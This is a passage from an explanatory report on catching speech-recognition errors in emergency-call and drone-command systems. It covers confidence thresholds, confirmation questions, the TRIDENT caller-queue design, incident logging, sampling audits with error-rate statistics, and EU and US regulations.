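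A sensible combination would leave the house number blank and prompt the call-taker to ask for it digit by digit. The caller answers "one five", the recogniser writes 15 with high confidence, and the call-taker, who also heard the answer, confirms it with a key. This takes about six seconds. An open question is safer than "Is that number fifty?", because a panicking caller might say yes even if the number is wrong. The software can then label the number as confirmed, so that a dispatcher who wasn't on the line knows the call-taker checked it.

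The dispatcher can send the ambulance towards Mill Lane without waiting for this exchange, since both addresses are on that street. If the line drops before the caller answers, the record should keep both house numbers, rather than just a gap, so that the crew can try both houses.

### Where to set the threshold

A higher threshold catches more errors but also interrupts the operator more often when the recogniser was right. Nowrin and Vertanen chose theirs from 480 trial recordings. At 0.93, the software flagged 85% of the recordings with an error and 25% of those without one. If the same rates applied to 1,000 emergency addresses, the results would be:

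| Addresses the recogniser gets wrong | Errors caught | Errors missed | Unnecessary questions | Questions that find an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 85 | 15 | 225 | 27% |
| 20 | 17 | 3 | 245 | 6% |

If each question takes five seconds, catching one error takes about 18 seconds of questions in the first row and 77 seconds in the second. That may be worthwhile for an address but not for the spelling of a caller's name.

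The right threshold therefore depends on the detail. The earlier rule for whether an alert is worth checking works here too, with H as the delay from a wrong entry and C as the time a question takes. If c is the confidence score, asking saves time on average when

(1 − c) × H > C

Suppose a wrong address delays a crew by ten minutes. A five-second question then saves time on average if the chance of an error is above about 0.8%, or equivalently if confidence is below about 0.992. If a misspelt name causes a delay of only 30 seconds, the confidence threshold falls to about 0.83.

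This calculation assumes that the scores are well calibrated and that the answer resolves the uncertainty. It also weights every second equally, although five seconds matter more to a patient who isn't breathing than to someone reporting a burglary.

A threshold as high as 0.992 may flag so many addresses that it would be simpler to confirm every one. Pilots similarly have to read back flight levels and runways, however clearly they heard them. Confirming every address takes more time but also catches errors that received high confidence scores. For less important details, a centre can use a lower threshold and accept some mistakes.

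### TRIDENT's queue for emergency callers

Galbraith and colleagues designed TRIDENT, published in December 2025, mainly for disasters in which callers outnumber dispatchers. A waiting caller describes the emergency in 15 to 30 seconds. A small computer transcribes the statement, and a language model extracts details such as the location and injuries. Other software checks the caller's pitch, loudness and vocal steadiness for signs of distress. All this normally takes 45 to 60 seconds, while the caller is waiting anyway.

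If the recogniser's confidence is below 0.7, the prompt instructs the language model to mark doubtful details, avoid inventing details, look for the location first and note similar-sounding alternatives. Below 0.4, the system produces very little structured output and flags the call for immediate human review. The dispatcher's screen shows the confidence score, recommends listening to the audio if the score is low, and plays it with one click.

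The system also sets the order in which callers reach a dispatcher by combining recognition confidence with scores for the urgency of the caller's words and for vocal distress. The dispatcher still decides how medically urgent each case is.

| Urgent words | Vocal distress | Queue if confidence is 0.7 or higher | Queue if confidence is lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Routine | Routine, with an audio check |
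| Yes | No | Elevated | Elevated |
| No | Yes | Moderate | Immediate |
| Yes | Yes | Immediate | Immediate |

Low confidence changes a caller's priority only when the voice sounds distressed but the transcript contains nothing urgent. Galbraith and colleagues reason that such a caller may have slipped into creole under stress. Moving that caller up is sensible because the transcript isn't reliable evidence that the problem is minor.

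TRIDENT's developers acknowledge that they haven't tested it on Caribbean emergency calls, optimised the thresholds, or checked the queue against the judgement of experienced dispatchers.

Their broader assumption that failed recognition signals distress is doubtful. Confidence can also fall because of wind, a bad line or people talking nearby, and some callers speak creole when they are calm. Suppose 20 of 100 waiting callers have life-threatening emergencies, and confidence is low for 60% of them and 40% of the others. Then 44 callers have low scores, but only 12 of them have life-threatening emergencies. In a hurricane, noise could affect nearly everyone and make the score even less informative.

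Requiring vocal distress as well should help, but detecting emotion is unreliable. Galbraith and colleagues cite research in which software recognised emotions with 63% accuracy on a standard set of recordings and 45.6% on real emergency calls. Software that identifies distress by a loud, high voice might miss it in a caller who is whispering or struggling to breathe.

The most worrying case is a calm caller whose speech the recogniser can't transcribe properly. In one of the paper's examples, "Pickney dem trap inna di fire" (children are trapped in the fire) scores 80 out of 100 for urgency. If the recogniser caught only the word "fire", the call would score 25 if the language model detected no threat to life, 40 if it detected a potential threat and 55 if it detected an imminent one. Anything under 50 counts as not urgent, so a calm caller would join the routine queue unless the model classified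 the threat as imminent from that one word. The system would then treat the lack of urgent words as evidence that nothing urgent had happened, even though the recogniser had missed most of what the caller said.

The rule for scores below 0.4 might prevent this by sending the call for immediate review. But the queue table makes no exception for such scores, and the paper doesn't specify which rule takes priority. A fast route takes about 12 seconds, but it is only for callers with very high vocal distress.

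It would be safer to treat the content of a poorly recognised call as unknown and put the call ahead of routine ones until somebody has listened to it. If each recording lasts 20 seconds, the 44 calls in the example would take about 15 minutes of staff time. That is a lot during a disaster, though someone other than a dispatcher could listen to them.

### Confirming commands to a drone swarm

TRIDENT uses doubt to decide whom a dispatcher hears first. Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models*, use it to decide whether a spoken command should take effect. Their policy for controlling groups of drones works in this order:

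1. Reject a command that the drone can't carry out in its current state, such as landing when it isn't flying.
2. Ask the operator to repeat a command whose confidence is below a lower threshold.
3. Check which drone the command is for, and seek clarification if more than one fits.
4. Ask for confirmation of any critical command, such as aborting a mission, however high the confidence.
5. Carry out other commands if confidence is above an upper threshold, and ask for confirmation if it lies between the two.

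The language model may also correct words by their sound, for instance changing "drone tree" to "drone three". When it does, it must lower its confidence by at least 0.1, so a corrected command is more likely to prompt a question than one that needed no correction.

Ameri and colleagues tested the software on synthetic speech in 14 voices, with no human operators. In noise, correcting words by their sound raised the share of commands with the right action and the right drone from 42.5% to 62.9%. The rate of wrongly executed critical commands fell from 0.414 to 0.153 in noise and from 0.320 to 0.074 on clean audio.

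These results show the benefit of the corrections but don't measure how well confirmation works. The policy requires the operator to confirm each critical command before it takes effect, so the test apparently counted commands without that step. An operator might catch most of the remaining errors or approve them out of habit. A language model produces the confidence scores from the transcript, so they may be high even when noise has changed the words.

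The rule for critical commands avoids that weakness because it doesn't depend on a score. It would suit an emergency address for the same reason, but confirmation is easier for a drone operator, who gave the command and can check it immediately, than for a call-taker, who may have to question a frightened caller. Ameri and colleagues also measure how often their system asks for help, since constant questions would make it unusable.

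Waiting for the operator to answer even one question can be dangerous if a drone is about to hit something. The drones also have a "suspend" command, which makes them stop and hover. If the software transcribes a command as "abort", it could suspend the drone at once and then prompt the operator to choose whether to end the mission.

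## Finding recognition errors after deployment

Some recognition errors will go unnoticed even with a well-designed display and a sensible confirmation question. A control room can find them later only by comparing the recording with the transcript, and an ordinary incident report seldom gives anyone a reason to do so.

### Why incident reports miss them

Suppose, in the Mill Lane example from the previous section, the call-taker accepts the recogniser's 50 instead of 15, and the crew loses six minutes looking for the caller. When a supervisor reviews the delay, the dispatch record and the crew's route agree on 50 Mill Lane, because both come from the same transcript. The supervisor will probably conclude that the caller gave the wrong number or that the call-taker failed to check it. The call-taker was the last person who could have changed the address, so it is easy to end the inquiry with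 them. Blaming the call-taker may be partly fair, but it won't stop the recogniser from confusing 15 with 50 on the next call.

Software that reviews calls can miss recognition errors. According to CISA, Hamilton County, Tennessee, uses a tool that detects keywords during calls and alerts supervisors to critical incidents. If such a tool relies on a transcript and the recogniser gets the keyword wrong, the supervisor receives no alert and has less reason to review the call.

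Public databases of AI incidents are instead limited by what journalists find out. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs one. Its entry *New Orleans Used AI to Answer 911 Calls Without Public Disclosure* is an AI-generated summary of news coverage. It classifies the case as a hazard because nobody had reported harm. The entry contains no audio, transcript or error rate. It lists the system's task as detecting events or anomalies, so someone searching for speech recognition failures might miss it.

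News coverage can also be wrong. TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (2026) explains that New Orleans uses AI only to screen some duplicate crash calls when no call-taker is free. No database can include an error that nobody noticed, so a short list of speech recognition incidents is weak evidence that they are rare.

### What an investigator needs

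To trace the Mill Lane error, an investigator needs the recording and a log of what each program did with it, all linked to the same call and timestamped by the same clock.

| Record | What the investigator can learn |
|---|---|
| Audio | Which number the caller gave |
| Original transcript and all later edits | Whether the recogniser, a correcting program or a person wrote 50 |
| Alternatives and confidence scores | Whether 15 was a close second that the call-taker never saw |
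| Versions of models, prompts and word lists | Whether an update introduced the error |
| Advice on the screen, with times | What the call-taker could see before deciding |
| The call-taker's response | Whether he or she accepted, changed or ignored the advice |

The investigator should listen to the recording before reading the transcript, since Fraser's experiments showed that a suggested wording can change what people hear. They should then write a correct transcript and run it through the rest of the system. If the advice is now right, the recognition error was enough to make it wrong. If the advice is still wrong, the language model would have failed even without the recognition error. A language model can answer the same input differently each time, so the investigator should run both the original and corrected transcripts several times.

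This test requires the software versions that were running during the call. If the vendor has since replaced them, the stored outputs may be the only evidence left. The investigator may also find several causes. Perhaps the recogniser misheard the number, the display hid the alternative and the call-taker didn't check. A report form with room for only one cause would omit the other two.

The most detailed guidance on such records comes from a March 2024 concept paper by EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, on AI that assists people or works alongside them. The paper recommends recording enough to reconstruct the order of a system's inputs and outputs, and to identify when communication between the system and its user deteriorated. This may require recording voices and capturing images of the user's workstation. The paper also recommends storing the results of automatic checks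 on the system's confidence.

EASA wants organisations to use these data for routine monitoring as well as accident investigations. Most recognition errors cause no accident, so investigations alone would miss them. For instance, a gradual fall in recognition confidence after a control room installs new radios could reveal a problem before anyone gets hurt.

Emergency recordings contain intimate details, so a centre has to limit who can hear them and how long it keeps them. CISA advises giving access only to people who need it. But if a centre deletes the audio after a few weeks and keeps the transcript for years, nobody can check the transcript against the audio when a complaint arrives after the deletion.

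### A sampling audit

To learn how often the recogniser makes mistakes, a centre also has to check calls that seemed to go well. A random sample gives a fair estimate of the overall error rate. The centre can add calls with low confidence scores, which should contain more errors, and calls that went badly, for example because a crew went to the wrong address or the caller had to ring back.

People should transcribe these calls without seeing the recogniser's text. A second person should transcribe some of them too, because people also mishear. Transcribers can note only what the audit is about, such as addresses and symptoms, which takes much less time than writing down every word.

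The results should give an error rate for each slot, such as two errors in 140 calls where the caller gave a house number. Dividing by all the calls in the sample would understate this rate, since many callers never give a house number. The consequence-aware scores described earlier can then give more weight to the errors that matter most.

Auditors must not simply pool the different samples. Suppose a centre takes 100,000 calls a year, and the software gives 5,000 of them low confidence scores. The auditors check 300 of these and find a wrong address in 45, or 15%. They also check 300 of the other 95,000 and find 3, or 1%. Pooling the samples gives an error rate of 8%, which is far too high. Weighting each by its share of calls gives

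0.05 × 15% + 0.95 × 1% = 1.7%

That is about 1,700 wrong addresses a year, about 950 of them in calls that the software scored as reliable. An audit of only the low-scoring calls would have missed more than half of the wrong addresses. The estimate of 950 is uncertain, because three errors in 300 calls are compatible with anything from about 200 to 2,800 a year.

Auditors can compare calls that had bad outcomes with similar calls that didn't. If 10% of delayed calls had a wrong address in the transcript, against 1% of similar calls without a delay, recognition errors would be a likely cause of some delays. Auditors can't use the calls with bad outcomes to estimate the overall error rate, because they chose those calls for their outcomes.

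The audit should also report error rates by accent, language and disability where the centre can identify them. Small groups need extra sampling. If only 30 of 300 random calls come from speakers of one dialect, the audit can detect a very high error rate for that group but not a moderately raised one. FireRescue1 reported that experts called for a public evaluation of Seattle's dispatch software, and such an audit could supply part of it.

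### When the sample contains no errors

A clean sample doesn't show that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the probability of finding no errors in n random calls is (1 − p)^n. The usual upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a sample of 300 calls contains no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is 1%. If the true rate were higher, the chance of finding no errors in the sample would be less than 5%.

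| Random calls checked, all without errors | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Whether 1% is acceptable depends on the number of calls and on what happens to them. NTIA's *Improving 9-1-1 Operations with Artificial Intelligence*, a US government fact sheet, reports that an AI system in Monterey County, California, received 9,635 calls in April 2024 and resolved 2,920 of them without a call-taker. The county's 911 director counts this as a 30% gain in efficiency. The fact sheet gives no figure for how many of those callers the system misunderstood. If the county had checked 300 of the 2,920 calls and found no errors, up to about 29 misunderstood calls that month would still be plausible.

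Rare errors are also easy to miss. If the system misunderstood one caller in 500, or about six a month, a random sample of 300 calls would have a 55% chance of containing no errors. Checking 3,000 calls would be expensive, but a centre can spread the work over a year, as long as the software and the mix of calls stay much the same.

### European rules for emergency calls

None of the EU rules or US federal guidance described here requires anyone to measure or report recognition errors separately from other errors. The EU's AI Act does set requirements for some of the software that makes recognition errors. It classifies an AI system as high-risk if its provider intends it to evaluate or classify emergency calls, dispatch emergency services or set priorities for dispatching them.

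The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify software as high-risk if it transcribes a call live and helps the call-taker judge its severity, much as the Copenhagen software did. A tool that only transcribes difficult calls and picks out keywords isn't high-risk, because it doesn't evaluate or classify the call.

That distinction is hard to maintain in practice. A tool that picks out "not breathing" has arguably begun to classify the call, and a wrong address in a plain transcript can delay an ambulance as long as a wrong priority can. Under the draft, developers can't avoid the rules by splitting up a cascade, because the Commission treats linked programs as one system if together they materially influence a decision. A recogniser that feeds a triage program therefore falls under the rules, while the same recogniser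 used only for notes may not.

Article 14 of the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and adding a human doesn't remove a system from that category. The people who oversee a system must be able to interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias and override the system when necessary. A silent error undermines this oversight because a call-taker who can override the software has no sign that an override is needed.

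The Act also requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and providers to declare their systems' accuracy. But a provider could apparently declare how often its software chose the right priority without separating speech recognition errors from errors in assigning priority.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them after delays in preparing technical standards. For systems on the list that includes emergency calls, they now start on 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Emergency software that qualifies as a medical device may instead fall under a part of the Act that starts on 2 August 2028. Public authorities may have longer for systems they already use, but high-risk systems intended for them must comply by 2 August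 2030, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*.

The guidelines could also change. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026), by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, notes that the Commission presented the draft on 19 May 2026 and that even the final version won't be binding.

A duty to report serious incidents starts on the same dates, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. These reports could reveal some recognition errors, but only if somebody first connects the harm to the software. If the supervisor in the Mill Lane example blames the caller, nobody will file a report.

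### European rules for air traffic control

The list that includes emergency calls doesn't include air traffic control, which has its own EU legislation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, an annotated copy of the July 2026 amendment, shows that officials must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when they write new aviation rules on AI safety components. The amendment itself doesn't require air traffic services to measure anything.

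It also narrows the definition of a safety component to systems that the provider intends to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software that only assists users or makes a service more efficient doesn't count. A readback checker would presumably qualify, but a recogniser that fills in radar labels to save controllers time might not, even though a wrong label could mislead a controller or a monitoring program.

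EASA's concept paper is more specific, but it is only guidance. It recommends that developers give an indication of confidence based on actual measurements or a calculation of uncertainty, and make it easy for users to detect when a spoken-language interface has misinterpreted them. The second recommendation is about people talking to an AI system, so it doesn't clearly cover software that listens to a controller and a pilot talking to each other.

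EASA is preparing more detailed rules. It proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, and *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to individual areas of aviation. EASA (2026) still described the specifications as a proposal in a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities. The paper suggests that authorities ask how an organisation will detect falling performance and unexpected behaviour after deployment, but sets no measure or threshold.

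The same paper suggests that a tool may not need formal qualification if its users fully and independently verify its output. A controller's glance at a radar label shouldn't count as full verification, since controllers in the Vienna trial left roughly half of the recogniser's errors uncorrected.

### Guidance for US 911 centres

US federal guidance covers data security more thoroughly than recognition errors. CISA's March 2025 overview recommends a risk assessment, a plan for introducing AI, an inventory of data and suitable encryption. It doesn't recommend measuring how often the software misrecognizes callers' words. NTIA promotes AI transcription as an accurate way to capture addresses and names, but gives no error rates.

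Professional standards may fill some of the gap. *APCO Announces the Final Approval and Publication of Quality Assurance* (2025), from APCO International, an association of emergency communications staff, introduces a revised standard for reviewing the work of call-takers and dispatchers. The revision includes scoring templates and more guidance on AI, though the announcement mentions no measure of recognition errors. Reviewers already listen to a sample of calls, so a centre could add such a measure with little extra work by having them check a few details in the transcript against the call. The sample would need to include random calls, because calls chosen for other reasons could give a misleading error rate.

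APCO International is also preparing a standard on AI in emergency centres. It announced the project in October 2025 and had formed a working group to write the standard. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Communications* lists training, cybersecurity, ethics and law among its planned topics. Many centres aren't waiting for the standard, according to the survey Carey reported.

Individual states can set further requirements, and a centre can add its own to its vendor contract. The contract could guarantee the centre access to the audio and logs, and require the vendor to give notice before updating the recogniser, because the audit results for one version may not apply to the next.
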